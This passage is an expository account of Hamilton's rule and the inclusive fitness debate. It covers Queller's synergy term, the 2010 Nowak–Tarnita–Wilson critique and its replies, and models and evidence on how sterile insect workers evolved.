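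Queller describes an interaction with three numbers. Performing the behaviour lowers an individual's number of offspring by c, whatever its partner does, and raises the partner's by b. If both perform it, each individual's number changes by a further d, which may be positive or negative. Together with the number of offspring each has if neither performs the behaviour, these three numbers can describe any interaction between two individuals who have the same two options, since there are only four possible outcomes.

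One of his examples of a positive d is distasteful insects with bright warning colours. A predator that eats a bright insect learns to avoid bright insects, which helps other bright ones but not dull ones. The hawk-dove game, in which animals compete for a resource that hawks fight over and doves share, has a negative d. A hawk takes something from any partner, but an animal gets injured only when two hawks meet.

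To see what synergy does to Hamilton's rule, suppose that birds live in pairs with r = ¼ and that a bird left to itself raises two offspring. Helping costs one offspring and gives the partner six. If both help, each loses one more, perhaps because both nests are unguarded while the birds are busy at each other's. So c = 1, b = 6 and d = −1, and the broods are:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
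|---|---|---|
| **Bird helps** | 2 − 1 + 6 − 1 = 6 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| **Bird does not help** | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 |

For simplicity, assume that birds with the helping allele always help, birds without it never do, and each bird passes on its type unchanged. With r = ¼, a quarter of birds have a partner with the same allele by descent. The other partners are effectively random draws from the population. If p is the share of helpers, a helper's partner helps with probability ¼ + ¾p, and a non-helper's partner with probability ¾p.

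A helper raises one offspring, plus five more if its partner helps, so helpers average 1 + 5 × (¼ + ¾p) = 2.25 + 3.75p. A non-helper raises two, plus six more if its partner helps, so non-helpers average 2 + 6 × ¾p = 2 + 4.5p. The helpers' advantage is the difference:

0.25 − 0.75p

This is positive when p is below one third and negative when it is above. Helping spreads when rare, declines when common, and settles at one third of the population. Every bird then averages 3.5 offspring, although a population made up entirely of helpers would average six. (What, if anything, an individual bird maximizes in such a population became a dispute of its own.)

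With fixed values of b and c, Hamilton's rule can't predict that helping will spread at one frequency and decline at another. If b = 6 and c = 1, then ¼ × 6 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so everybody should end up helping. Counting the extra loss as a smaller benefit, with b = 5, gives the same prediction. Counting it as a larger cost, with c = 2, gives the opposite prediction, that nobody helps.

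Queller's correction is to give the synergy its own term:

rb + sd > c

He calls s a coefficient of synergism. In this game it is the chance that a helper's partner also helps, ¼ + ¾p, so the condition becomes 1.5 − (¼ + ¾p) > 1, which is true when p is less than one third. Unlike r, s depends on the frequency of helpers, which is how that frequency enters the rule.

A positive d has the opposite effect. If c = 1, b = 2 and d = +1, the helpers' advantage is −0.25 + 0.75p. Helping then declines when fewer than a third of birds help and spreads to the whole population when more than a third do.

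### The same game in regression form

The regression form has no term for synergy, so one might expect it to fail here too. It doesn't. The table gives the results of fitting it to the original game, with d = −1, at three frequencies:

| Share of helpers | Helpers' average brood | Non-helpers' average brood | Difference | Fitted b | Fitted c | ¼b − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.625 | 2.45 | +0.175 | 5.74 | 1.26 | +0.175 |
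| One third | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 4.7 | −0.2 | 5.44 | 1.56 | −0.2 |

The rule correctly predicts that helping spreads at 10%, stays constant at one third and declines at 60%. It also gives the exact size of the difference between helpers and non-helpers. But b and c change across the three cases, even though the effects of helping stay the same.

The payoff table shows why. Helping costs a bird one offspring if its partner doesn't help (two falls to one) and two if its partner does (eight falls to six). The fitted equation has a single cost, c, which is a weighted average of the two. With 10% helpers, the best fit gives the cost of 1 a weight of 74% and the cost of 2 a weight of 26%, so c is 1.26. With 60% helpers, the weights are 44% and 56%, and c is 1.56. Similarly, help is worth six offspring to a partner that doesn't help and five to one that does, and the same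 weights give a b of 5.74 with 10% helpers and 5.44 with 60%. The weights change with the share of helpers because they depend on how many birds are in each kind of pair. As helpers go from very rare to almost universal, c rises from 1.2 to 1.8 and b falls from 5.8 to 5.2, while r stays at ¼.

If d were zero, the cost and benefit would be the same with every partner, and the fit would give b = 6 and c = 1 at every frequency. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) argues that the fitted values change with frequency because the equation lacks a term for pairs in which both birds help. With that term added, the fit gives b = 6, c = 1 and d = −1 whatever the share of helpers, and the resulting rule is the one Queller proposed in 1985.

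The regression form therefore gives the right answer only for the population it was fitted to. Applying b = 5.74 and c = 1.26, the values from the population with 10% helpers, at 60% would wrongly predict that helping is still spreading. Critics later used this to argue that the rule is empty.

### What biologists claimed for the rule

In his 1985 abstract, Queller called his model "general, exact, simple and empirically useful" and said that Hamilton's rule covers reciprocity as well as kin selection. If birds help those that help them, a bird with the helping allele is more likely to receive help, and the calculation is the same whether the reason is shared ancestry or reciprocity. In his 1992 abstract, he answered critics who had called Hamilton's rule inexact or too narrow by describing the gene-based rule as "very general" and still simple.

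According to Frank, the strongest of these criticisms came from population geneticists, who model how particular genes combine and pass to offspring. They objected that such details can change the outcome of selection. Hamilton himself judged his rule against their models. He would first solve a problem with a genetic or game-theory model, then interpret the answer in terms of r, b and c.

Frank's own experience was one reason to trust the shortcut. He took Hamilton's graduate seminar in 1979 and then studied the sex ratios of fig wasps, using genetic models that became very complicated. The answers, however, were easy to explain in terms of kinship. For example, an extra son is worth less to a mother the more closely she is related to the males he will compete with. Frank eventually found he could derive the same results directly from the Price equation, at least under the assumptions biologists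 commonly made.

Some biologists also hoped that the Price equation would let them describe kin selection and group selection in the same terms. In his other 1992 paper, *Quantitative genetics, inclusive fitness, and group selection*, Queller uses it to derive equations for both and concludes that the group selection equation is no more general than the inclusive fitness equation.

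## 2010 to 2011: The attack on inclusive fitness theory and the reply of 137 authors

By 2010 biologists had worked with Hamilton's theory for more than forty years, and E. O. Wilson had been one of its main advocates. His *Sociobiology* gave haplodiploidy a central role in explaining sterile workers. But termites are eusocial without being haplodiploid, and biologists later found eusocial beetles, shrimp and mole rats that aren't haplodiploid either. Most haplodiploid species also have no workers. "It was getting tattered," Wilson told the journalist Carl Zimmer (2010) for an article in *The New York Times*.

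Wilson published his doubts in a 2008 article. Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist at Harvard, read it and contacted him. Nowak and his colleague Corina Tarnita were already studying the mathematics of natural selection, and Wilson joined them. Many people believed that Wilson had changed his mind about group selection, though Discover's *E O Wilson against Hamiltonian inclusive fitness* disputed that at the time.

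*Nature* featured *The evolution of eusociality* on its cover on 26 August 2010. In the six-page paper, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) argued that biologists do not need inclusive fitness. Tarnita led the mathematical work, which appeared in a 43-page online supplement. Nowak compared inclusive fitness to an epicycle, one of the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the paths of the planets to make their predictions accurate. The paper also offered a new account of how insect colonies evolved, which provoked a separate dispute.

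### The case against inclusive fitness

Nowak and colleagues considered a population with two strategies, such as helping and not helping, in which mutation keeps reintroducing both so that neither disappears for good. They derived a condition that determines which strategy is more common on average over a very long time, for any mutation rate and any strength of selection. The condition requires only each individual's own fitness, given everything that happens to it. They called this approach "standard natural selection theory".

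They then asked what further assumptions inclusive fitness needs to answer the same question exactly. Selection must be weak, meaning that the behaviour affects fitness so little that all individuals have nearly the same fitness. Effects must be additive, and individuals must interact in pairs. This rules out synergy and the many tasks in an insect colony that need several workers at once.

The population must also have a special structure. It can be fixed, so that individuals always have the same neighbors. If it changes over time, all individuals must compete equally to reproduce, however far apart they live, and any two must either interact or not, with no degrees in between. Nowak and colleagues thought real populations were unlikely to meet all these conditions.

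They proved that inclusive fitness gives the same answer as the standard approach when the conditions hold. So they asked why anyone should keep a theory that works in a few cases when the standard approach works in all of them.

### Birds around a lake

Biologists often use relatedness as a guide without building a full model of the population. Nowak and colleagues argued that this is misleading, and in their supplement they illustrated why with an example of individuals arranged in a ring, like birds with territories around a lake.

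Each bird has two neighbours. A helper gives up one unit of food and supplies two units to each neighbour. Offspring behave like their parent and settle next door, so after many generations the shore consists of long stretches of helpers and long stretches of non-helpers. Neighbours are almost always of the same type, which makes the relatedness between them close to 1. Only the borders between stretches can move, and the birds near a border have the following amounts of food:

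| Second-last helper | Last helper | First non-helper | Second non-helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose that well-fed birds breed more often and that each new offspring evicts one of its parent's neighbours at random. The border between helpers and non-helpers moves only if the last helper's offspring evicts the first non-helper, or the first non-helper's offspring evicts the last helper. The non-helper has more food, so non-helpers advance. Larger gifts would not change this, because each of these two birds has exactly one helpful neighbour and would gain equally.

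Suppose instead that birds die at random and that the offspring of the two neighbours compete for the empty territory. If the last helper dies, the second-last helper (3 units) competes with the first non-helper (2 units). If the first non-helper dies, the last helper (1 unit) competes with the second non-helper (0 units). Helpers have the advantage both times, so helping spreads, as it does whenever the total benefit is more than twice the cost.

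Relatedness is the same on both shores, but helping spreads on only one. Helping also does not spread in a large, freely mixing population, where r is 0, so a relatedness of 0 and a relatedness near 1 can lead to the same result.

Nowak and colleagues concluded that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". In many models, helping spreads when some number is greater than c/b, but that number usually isn't relatedness. In the shore example where birds die first, the number is ½, although r is close to 1.

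They didn't say that inclusive fitness gives the wrong answer in this example. Their point was that the calculation has to include every bird whose fitness changes, and not only the birds that receive food. One act of helping changes the fitness of up to seven birds. The table gives the effects in arbitrary units:

| | Helper | Each bird next door | Each bird two doors away | Each bird three doors away |
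|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Birds die first** | −1 | +1 | +½ | −1 |
| **Offspring evict neighbours** | −3 | +2½ | −1 | 0 |

When birds die first, the bird two doors away benefits because it competes with the hungry helper for the territory between them. The bird three doors away loses because it competes with a neighbour the helper has fed. Each row adds up to zero because the number of territories is fixed, so one bird can gain only if another loses. The outcome therefore depends on how relatedness falls with distance. If relatedness drops by 0.01 with each door, the first row gives −1 + 2 × 0.99 + 0.98 − 2 × 0.97 = +0.02, so helping spreads. The second row gives −3 + 5 × 0.99 − 2 × 0.98 = −0.01, so helping declines.

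Both answers are right, but reaching them takes more work than tracking the border. Inclusive fitness isn't the simpler method in this example, though its defenders often call it that. It was simpler for the pairs of sisters in Hamilton's kind of problem, where one act changes the fitness of two birds.

### 137 signatures

*Nature* published five critical letters on 24 March 2011, along with a reply from the three authors. *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011) had the most authors of the five letters, with 137, including Charnov, Grafen, Queller, Gardner and West. Two of the other letters were mainly about insect colonies.

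Some of the critics were also angry with the journal. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist who signed the letter, claimed in *Big dust-up about kin selection* (2011), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, that *Nature* had published the paper only because two famous Harvard scientists were among its authors and it was bound to cause controversy. He gave no evidence of how the editors made their decision. The theorists François Rousset and Sébastien Lion, who also signed, published a longer critique, *Much ado about nothing* (2011). They called the *Nature* paper's format, a short illustrated essay resting on a long mathematical appendix, an obstacle to scientific communication.

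Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, took the number of signatories as a sign of how strongly people had reacted to the paper and how central Hamilton's theory remained. A reader commenting on Why Evolution Is True's *Dawkins on Nowak et al. and kin selection* (2011) objected that "Look, there are lots of us!" is not a great argument in science. The signatures are some evidence that people who study social behaviour have found the theory useful, but they have no bearing on whether a theorem needs a particular assumption.

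### One theory or two

Abbot and colleagues denied that inclusive fitness theory and "standard natural selection theory" are separate theories. They wrote that inclusive fitness theory is based on population genetics, so it's no surprise that the two approaches make identical predictions. In *Inclusive fitness in evolution*, Ferriere and Michod (2011) similarly saw "only one paradigm", natural selection driven by interactions of all kinds, and thought that inclusive fitness had helped to develop it.

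In *Nowak et al. reply*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2011) still distinguished inclusive fitness theory, which requires each individual's fitness to be a sum of parts caused by particular individuals' actions, from the standard approach, which doesn't. They also complained that the critics had misread them, since they had never said that relatedness is unimportant, only that the standard approach already captures its effects.

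So both sides agreed that the two methods give the same answer wherever both apply. Nowak and colleagues concluded that one of them is redundant, while Abbot and colleagues concluded that inclusive fitness is sound. Both conclusions can be true, because a second way of counting the same offspring can be correct but unnecessary. Whether it is worth having depends on whether it helps people find or understand results.

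*In defence of inclusive fitness theory* (Herre and Wcislo, 2011) led Nowak and colleagues to make a small factual correction. Wcislo had run some of the bee experiments that the 2010 paper cited. That paper had emphasized insects that feed their larvae repeatedly as they grow, but Nowak and colleagues agreed in their reply that the bees instead stock each cell with food before the egg hatches. They said this didn't affect their argument.

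### The "stringent assumptions"

Abbot and colleagues denied that inclusive fitness needs weak selection, additive effects, interactions in pairs or special population structures. They wrote that Hamilton's original formulations did not make all of these assumptions, and that later work had shown that none is necessary. In 1964 Hamilton let an animal affect any number of neighbours, so he never needed interactions in pairs, but he did assume that effects add up. Queller's 1992 derivation removed that assumption.

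The critics thought that Nowak and colleagues had mistaken simplifications in particular models for requirements of the theory. All models simplify, including the 2010 paper's model of insect colonies, which assumes that a single gene controls whether daughters stay and help and that each queen mates only once.

Rousset and Lion found a more specific mistake in the argument that Hamilton's rule almost never holds. The b and c in that argument are payoffs, such as the units of food on the lake shore, but in Hamilton's rule they are effects on fitness. Calculating those effects requires following the behaviour's consequences through a whole life cycle, including who then competes with whom. A bird that receives two units of food doesn't gain two offspring if its better-fed neighbours now compete with it for the same territory. Rousset and Lion added that Hamilton had understood this and others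 had repeated it for decades, but they granted that expositions of the theory often leave the distinction implicit.

Rousset and Lion also explained why biologists settle for the weak-selection version of the theory. Researchers studying behaviour usually want to know roughly which way selection pushes a trait, and don't know which alleles are involved. If a mutation changes behaviour only slightly, its effect on fitness is small and roughly additive, even when the behaviour involves synergy. Rousset and Lion admitted that this approximation can't settle every question about whether a trait is stable once it has evolved. But the same limits apply to standard methods that don't mention kinship, and Rousset and Lion did not think that Nowak and colleagues had overcome them.

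They were also unimpressed by the supplement's general condition. They traced it to Price's 1970 article and said that one of its equations was identical to one published in 2007. The condition isn't fully general either, because its derivation assumes clonal reproduction and a constant population size. Often only a computer can evaluate it, which gives a number without an explanation. Working out the lake example by hand shows that the outcome depends on the border, whereas a simulation would show only that helpers won.

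Nowak and colleagues answered the point about generality by distinguishing two ways of reading the rule. If b and c are properties of an individual's action, they wrote, the rule almost never holds. If they are the generalized quantities in Queller's version, they depend on the entire population, and the rule has "no explanatory power for theory or experiment". The earlier example of synergy, in which the fitted b and c changed as helpers became more common, illustrates this dependence. This second objection differs from the 2010 claim that the rule almost never holds, since the generalized rule could hold in every population and still explain nothing. They were also not persuaded that the theory describes evolution in general, since no version of it tracks how gene frequencies change over many generations.

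Readers argued over the same point in the comments under Coyne's post. One objected that in rb > c every term depends on the others, so nobody can change one and predict what follows. Another replied that biologists can treat r, b and c as functions of the trait and solve for the trait value at which selection stops pushing it up or down. Researchers have used this method to study sex ratios.

Neither side changed its position much afterwards. In *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, Nowak and Allen (2015) still held that attempts to rebut the 2010 paper relied on "dubious mathematics" and misrepresented its results.

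### Sex ratios as a test

Nowak and colleagues had called the results of four decades of inclusive fitness theory "meagre". Abbot and colleagues replied with a list of sixteen research areas in which the theory had guided observation and experiment. The list included spite, cannibalism, alarm calls, the virulence of parasites, and conflict between parents and offspring. They examined one area in detail, sex allocation, which is how parents divide their investment between sons and daughters.

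Coyne described the typical case of wasps that lay their eggs in a fly pupa, where the young mate with one another before they leave. A mother that has the pupa to herself needs only enough sons to fertilize her daughters, because more sons would only compete with their brothers. If an unrelated mother also uses the pupa, extra sons become worthwhile because they can take matings from the other mother's sons.

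A small calculation gives the prediction for two mothers. Suppose that each lays 20 eggs, that one of them lays 5 sons and 15 daughters, and that all the daughters mate. Each daughter goes on to have a brood, and the sons share the fathering of these broods equally. The table counts the broods descended from the other mother, depending on how many sons she lays:

| Her sons | Her daughters | Broods through daughters | Broods through sons | Total |
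|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 × 31/9 = 13.8 | 29.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 × 30/10 = 15 | 30 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 | 6 × 29/11 = 15.8 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 × 25/15 = 16.7 | 26.7 |

She does best with 5 sons, a quarter of her eggs, so neither mother gains by changing. A lone mother would do best with one son, and with many mothers the best proportion of sons approaches a half. This calculation ignores haplodiploidy, which changes the figures slightly. Coyne wrote that observations have amply confirmed the pattern, though nobody has measured fitness exactly.

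According to Abbot and colleagues, the theory explains how sex allocation varies with population density, inbreeding, dispersal, death rates and other factors, in organisms from protozoan parasites to mammals and plants. They reported that it had accounted for up to 96% of the variation in sex ratios between species and up to 66% within species, compared with an average of 5.4% for all studies in ecology and evolution. The comparison favours the theory because it sets the best results in one field against the average of many. But 96% is remarkable for field biology, and it makes "meagre" hard to defend as a description of the theory's results.

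Nowak and colleagues replied that a precise understanding of sex ratios rests on population genetics and doesn't require inclusive fitness. Zimmer, in *Inclusive fitness return to the wrestling ring*, complained that they neither explained why nor cited anyone who had. But the wasp table supports Nowak and colleagues, because it counts a mother's descendants without using relatedness. Kinship comes in only afterwards, to explain why additional sons add so little to that count.

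Ants are a better example of what relatedness contributes. Zimmer reported that workers in some species raise about three females for every male. Where the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is ¾ to her sisters and ¼ to her brothers. When females outnumber males by three to one, each male has on average three times as many offspring as each female. To a worker, a brother is then worth ¼ × 3 and a sister ¾ × 1, so workers gain nothing by changing the ratio. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters and would do better with equal investment in each. A population geneticist could derive this by following alleles, but comparing relatedness gives the answer in two lines and suggests that queens and workers should be in conflict.

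The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a test. Nowak and colleagues knew of no study that had made an exact inclusive fitness calculation for an animal population and then checked the result. Rousset and Lion answered that physicists test a theory of gravity by checking its predictions, not by separately measuring every force on a planet. They said biologists test inclusive fitness theory the same way, usually by comparing species or populations that live in different conditions. This is a reasonable defence of the sex ratio work, which does test predictions. But both methods predict the same sex ratios, so biologists can't use sex ratios to choose between them. The evidence counts against the charge that the theory has been unproductive, but leaves open whether biologists could have managed without it.

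### What each side meant by the theory

*The validity and value of inclusive fitness theory* (Bourke, 2011) reviewed these and older criticisms and concluded that they fail. Whether one agrees depends partly on how one defines the theory. Nowak and colleagues often meant Hamilton's 1964 measure, and they reprinted his definition in their answer. Their criticism of additivity is correct about that measure but doesn't apply to the regression form. Their other criticism, that the fitted b and c explain nothing, is directed at the regression form.

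In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) cleared up some of the confusion by distinguishing three versions of Hamilton's rule. The general version is always true, the approximate version assumes weak selection, and the special version needs further restrictive assumptions. When Nowak and colleagues wrote that the rule almost never holds, they were discussing something like the special version. Abbot and colleagues were relying on the general version when they said that no restrictive assumption is needed. But researchers who study sex ratios mostly use the approximate version. Its successes therefore don't show that the general version is informative, and its accuracy doesn't follow from the proof of the general version.

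Birch later defended parts of both positions. He accepted that the regression form is a poor tool for prediction but thought it useful for organizing research. He also argued that Hamilton's individual measure is approximately right when selection is weak in the way that Hamilton thought produced complex adaptations.

Abbot and colleagues wrote that natural selection explains why organisms appear designed, and that inclusive fitness theory explains what the design is for, because selection leads organisms to become adapted "as if to maximize their inclusive fitness". None of the three versions of the rule establishes this claim about individuals. The rule is about alleles, and Hamilton's 1964 proof was about a population's average. Abbot and colleagues also cited a 2006 paper by Grafen that offered a more formal argument about individuals. Nowak and colleagues replied that nobody had clearly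 stated in mathematical terms "what should be maximized and for which process".

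## 2010 to 2015: The dispute over how sterile workers evolved

Nowak and colleagues criticized inclusive fitness theory and also wanted to explain sterile workers without it. They argued that colony members are close kin because daughters stay with their mother, and that kinship did not cause colony life to evolve. Critics first responded with evidence about how many males the ancestors of ants, bees and wasps mated with, and later reran the 2010 paper's model.

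### Sisters, brothers and daughters

Hamilton suggested that sterile workers evolved so often in the Hymenoptera (ants, bees and wasps) because females in that order are more closely related to their full sisters than to their own daughters. This haplodiploidy hypothesis fitted what biologists knew in the 1960s and 1970s, when almost every known eusocial group belonged to the Hymenoptera.

The argument that haplodiploidy favors sterile workers because full sisters are related by 3/4 leaves out brothers, to whom a female is related by only 1/4. If her mother produces equal numbers of sons and daughters, a worker's average relatedness to the young she raises is (3/4 + 1/4) ÷ 2 = 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. Raising mostly sisters doesn't help if every colony does it. At three females to each male, the ratio found in some ants, each male has on average three times as many offspring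 as each female, so a brother is worth as much to a worker as a sister. But a female that left to breed would also benefit from the shortage of males. If she had three daughters for every son, her offspring would be worth an average of (3 × 1/2 + 1 × 3/2) ÷ 4 = 3/4 to her, the same as the siblings she would have raised. Workers gain from haplodiploidy only if their own colony raises a larger share of females than other colonies do.

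By the 1990s biologists knew of enough eusocial animals without haplodiploidy that the association between haplodiploidy and eusociality was no longer statistically significant. Nowak and colleagues also listed haplodiploid groups with no known eusocial species. Nobody has found one among the about 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and their close relatives, all of which are haplodiploid, or among the 4,000 known species of sawflies and horntails, which also belong to the generally haplodiploid order Hymenoptera.

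The idea that haplodiploidy helps eusociality evolve still has defenders. *Gene dynamics of haplodiploidy favor eusociality in the Hymenoptera*, published in 2022, reaches that conclusion by counting the copies of an altruism allele among the young that leave a nest over a season, assuming that the mother mated only once.

### What the failure says about Hamilton's rule

The haplodiploidy hypothesis was a guess about where relatedness is unusually high, but Hamilton's rule also includes the benefit and cost of helping, so high relatedness alone is not enough to produce workers. Many parasitoid wasps, for example, lay their eggs in a caterpillar and leave. A daughter who stayed behind would have no nest to guard and no larvae to feed, so her help would bring almost no benefit.

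Nowak and colleagues acknowledged that the hypothesis could be wrong without inclusive fitness theory being wrong, but they thought other evidence also counted against the theory. Animals that reproduce by cloning are as closely related to their family as possible, yet gall-making aphids are the only major group of them known to have become eusocial. Close kinship can also harm a colony, since genetically varied honeybee colonies resist disease better and keep the nest at a steadier temperature. This evidence shows that relatedness isn't sufficient and that established colonies can do well with less of it, but not that the first colonies could have formed without it.

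### An allele for staying at home

Nowak and colleagues proposed that eusociality evolves in stages, beginning with the formation of groups. They argued that the most important factor is a nest that takes a lot of work to build, is easy to defend and is close to food. All the groups known to contain simple eusocial species have such nests, including the shrimp that live inside sponges. By contrast, some beetles of the genus *Pselaphacus* lead their larvae to fungi to eat but have no nest. Parental care of this kind is common in insects and has never led to eusociality.

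Other useful traits evolve before workers do, because they help solitary mothers. When experimenters forced solitary bees of two genera to live together, the bees divided the foraging, tunnelling and guarding between them. A solitary bee normally moves on to the next job when the last one is finished. If another bee is already doing a job, the same habit leads her to do something else, so the work is divided without any genes for dividing it.

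The third stage is a mutation that stops grown daughters from leaving. It need not create a new behaviour. Nowak and colleagues knew of no such gene, but they cited comparable cases in which a loss of ability had large social effects. For instance, some variants of one fire ant gene greatly reduce workers' ability to recognize ants from other colonies, and ants with these variants form dense supercolonies across much of the southern United States.

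After that, selection acts on what the colony does together, and competition between colonies eventually produces specialized castes. The queen and her workers share the genes that make one a queen and another a worker, and differ in how those genes are expressed. Nowak and colleagues therefore treated workers as an extension of the queen, or as "robots" that she builds. On this view there is no altruism to explain. One asks only whether a queen whose daughters sometimes stay leaves more new queens than one whose daughters always go. (Whether a whole colony can act as a single maximizing individual is a separate question.)

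### The colony model

The model in the 2010 paper follows a recessive allele, *a*. A daughter with two copies stays at the nest with probability q, and all other offspring leave. Because a daughter inherits one copy from each parent, a mother has workers only if both she and her mate carry *a*.

Nowak and colleagues also built a simpler version in which a daughter is genetically identical to her mother. It tracks how many colonies there are of each size. The number of three-member colonies, for example, rises when a colony of two keeps a daughter or a colony of four loses a worker, and falls when a colony of three gains or loses a member. A colony ends when its queen dies. The paper's main example used these quantities, with capital letters here to separate the birth rate from Hamilton's benefit:

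| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a daughter stays as a worker | Varied |
| m | Colony size, including the queen, at which workers start to help | 3 |
| B₀, D₀ | Birth and death rates of a queen in a smaller colony | 0.5, 0.1 |
| B, D | Birth and death rates of a queen in a colony of size m or more | 4, 0.01 |
| α | Death rate of workers | 0.1 |
| η | Strength of crowding, which lowers all birth rates | 0.01 |

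With these numbers, the allele for staying takes over for some values of q. Two workers have to multiply the queen's birth rate by eight and cut her death rate by 90%. If the birth rate rises by less, solitary life prevails. Nowak and colleagues concluded that eusociality is hard to evolve, although the allele for staying is harder to replace once it is common.

The requirement is much lower if a single worker provides the whole benefit (m = 2) and workers never die. Staying can then spread for some q if

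B − 2D > 2(B₀ − D₀)

One can derive this condition by comparing a mother and daughter who stay together with the same two living apart. Suppose the population is growing without crowding, and count a solitary queen as worth 1. Solitary lineages grow at the rate B₀ − D₀, so a daughter born later founds a smaller share of the future population. A queen with a worker produces daughters at rate B. The value of her future output falls at the rate D + B₀ − D₀, because she may die (D) and everyone else is multiplying (B₀ − D₀). If almost all her daughters leave, she is worth B ÷ (D + B₀ − D₀). She and her daughter would be worth 2 living apart, so staying together is favored if B ÷ (D + B₀ − D₀) is larger than 2, and rearranging gives the condition.

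This is also Hamilton's rule with r = 1. The daughter gives up 1, the value of being a queen, and her genetically identical mother must gain more than 1. With the birth and death rates in the table, B has to be above 0.82, which is well under twice the solitary rate.

Requiring two workers raises the minimum B considerably, because the first worker gives up breeding and adds nothing until the second arrives. The same calculation for m = 3, still without crowding or worker deaths, gives a minimum B of 3.69, which is reached only when a third of daughters stay. If fewer stay, many queens die before they have two workers, and if more stay, too few leave to found new colonies.

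Chance also makes it harder for eusociality to evolve, and a model of average numbers can't represent this. *Risk management of solitary and eusocial reproduction* (2014) adds random births and deaths to the 2010 model to find the probability that a single eusocial foundress starts a lasting lineage. She begins with no workers, so at first she is as likely to die as a solitary female, but fewer of her daughters leave to reproduce.

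### When a sibling is worth an offspring

Nowak and colleagues (2010) wrote that in their model "relatedness does not drive the evolution of eusociality". In *Only full-sibling families evolved eusociality*, one of the five critical letters in *Nature*, Boomsma, Beekman and colleagues (2011) objected that the paper overlooked the well-established fact that eusociality has arisen only in families where a mother lives with offspring who are all full siblings.

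An animal with two sets of chromosomes is related by 1/2 to both its own offspring and its full siblings. A helper therefore breaks even if it gives up one offspring to add one full sibling to its mother's brood, and any better exchange favours helping. Hamilton's rule gives the same result when the parents mate for life. If a helper gives up c offspring to add b siblings, each sibling is the offspring of both parents, and the helper is related to each parent by 1/2. Helping is then favoured when ½b + ½b > c, or b > c. Counting only the mother's half would give ½b > c, which requires more than two extra siblings for each offspring lost. That stricter requirement does apply if the mother has changed mates, because the new father is unrelated to the helper.

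Haplodiploid animals have the same averages, as long as the mother raises equal numbers of sons and daughters and her mates share the fathering of daughters equally:

| Mother's mates | Worker's relatedness to sisters | To brothers | Average | Siblings needed to replace one offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1⅓ |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1/4 | 0.3 | 1⅔ |
| Very many | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |

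Boomsma's monogamy hypothesis is that permanently sterile workers evolve only when the mother mates with one male for life. Selection would then favor helping if it had even a slight, lasting advantage over breeding alone. Termites fit the hypothesis as well as ants do, because it doesn't depend on how sex is determined.

### The mating habits of 267 species

E. O. Wilson suggested in 2005 that high relatedness was a consequence of colony life. Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues tested this idea in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality* (2008), two years before the *Nature* paper. If kinship was unimportant at the start, there is no reason to expect the founders of eusocial lineages to have mated with only one male.

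Researchers collected data on how many males each female mates with in 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants. Eusociality evolved independently nine times in the order Hymenoptera, to which these insects belong, and the data covered eight of those lineages, all except the allodapine bees. The researchers placed the species on a family tree and calculated which ancestral mating habits would best account for those of living species. Single mating came out as ancestral in all eight lineages. The estimated probability that it was not ancestral ranged from less than 0.0001 in one group of wasps to 0.043 in the lineage that includes paper wasps. Multiple mating, as in honeybees, evolved later.

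Hughes and colleagues also compared species whose workers can still mate and become queens elsewhere with species whose workers have lost this ability. Inclusive fitness theory predicts that queens should take many mates only after workers have lost it, because each extra mate makes the young less valuable to workers that can still leave and breed. Hughes and colleagues found no species in which queens have more than two effective mates and workers can still become queens. In the lineages where queens came to mate with several males, workers had lost the ability earlier or at about the same time. The honeybees and ants that Nowak and colleagues cited for the benefits of genetic variety belong to such lineages, so they are poor guides to the first colonies.

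Hughes and colleagues admitted that their data couldn't show whether single mating came before eusociality or evolved along with it. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, raised a more damaging objection. If most ancestral Hymenoptera mated once, it isn't surprising that the ancestors of the eusocial ones did too. The same method would show that all eight lineages had haplodiploid ancestors, which is true of the whole order and so proves nothing about eusociality. Showing that single mating made a difference would require solitary lineages that mated multiply, had a similar opportunity to become eusocial, and didn't. The objection applies less directly to the second comparison, which is among eusocial species, but other explanations are possible there too. For example, large colonies may benefit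 more from genetic variety and may also be more likely to have specialized workers.

### Running the 2010 model again

Nowak and colleagues never varied relatedness in their model, so they couldn't have learned from it whether relatedness matters. Liao, Rong and Queller varied it in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015), using the simpler version of the model, in which mothers and daughters are identical. They first reproduced the 2010 results and then changed one assumption at a time.

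To lower relatedness, they moved some daughters between nests before the daughters decided whether to stay. Each daughter remained with her own mother with probability r and otherwise went to a random mother. Helping evolved less easily as r fell. When r was zero, the allele for staying failed even if workers raised the queen's birth rate from 0.5 to 500, because workers at random nests were in effect helping strangers, which does not spread the allele.

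Liao and colleagues then tested the idea that workers are the queen's robots. In the 2010 model, the allele acts in the daughter who stays or leaves, so the queen doesn't control her. In their second version, the resident queen's genes determine whether the young in her nest stay, including other females' offspring. Eusociality evolved under much broader conditions in this version, and lower relatedness made it easier still, because the queen was using other females' daughters. The two versions gave the same result when relatedness was 1. At any lower value, there were conditions under which selection favours both queens that keep daughters at home and daughters that leave.

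A theory that treats workers as parts of the queen would leave out this conflict, which is common in real colonies. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, a 2023 review, lists matricide, fighting and egg eating among the forms of conflict. In some species, workers also police one another's attempts to reproduce.

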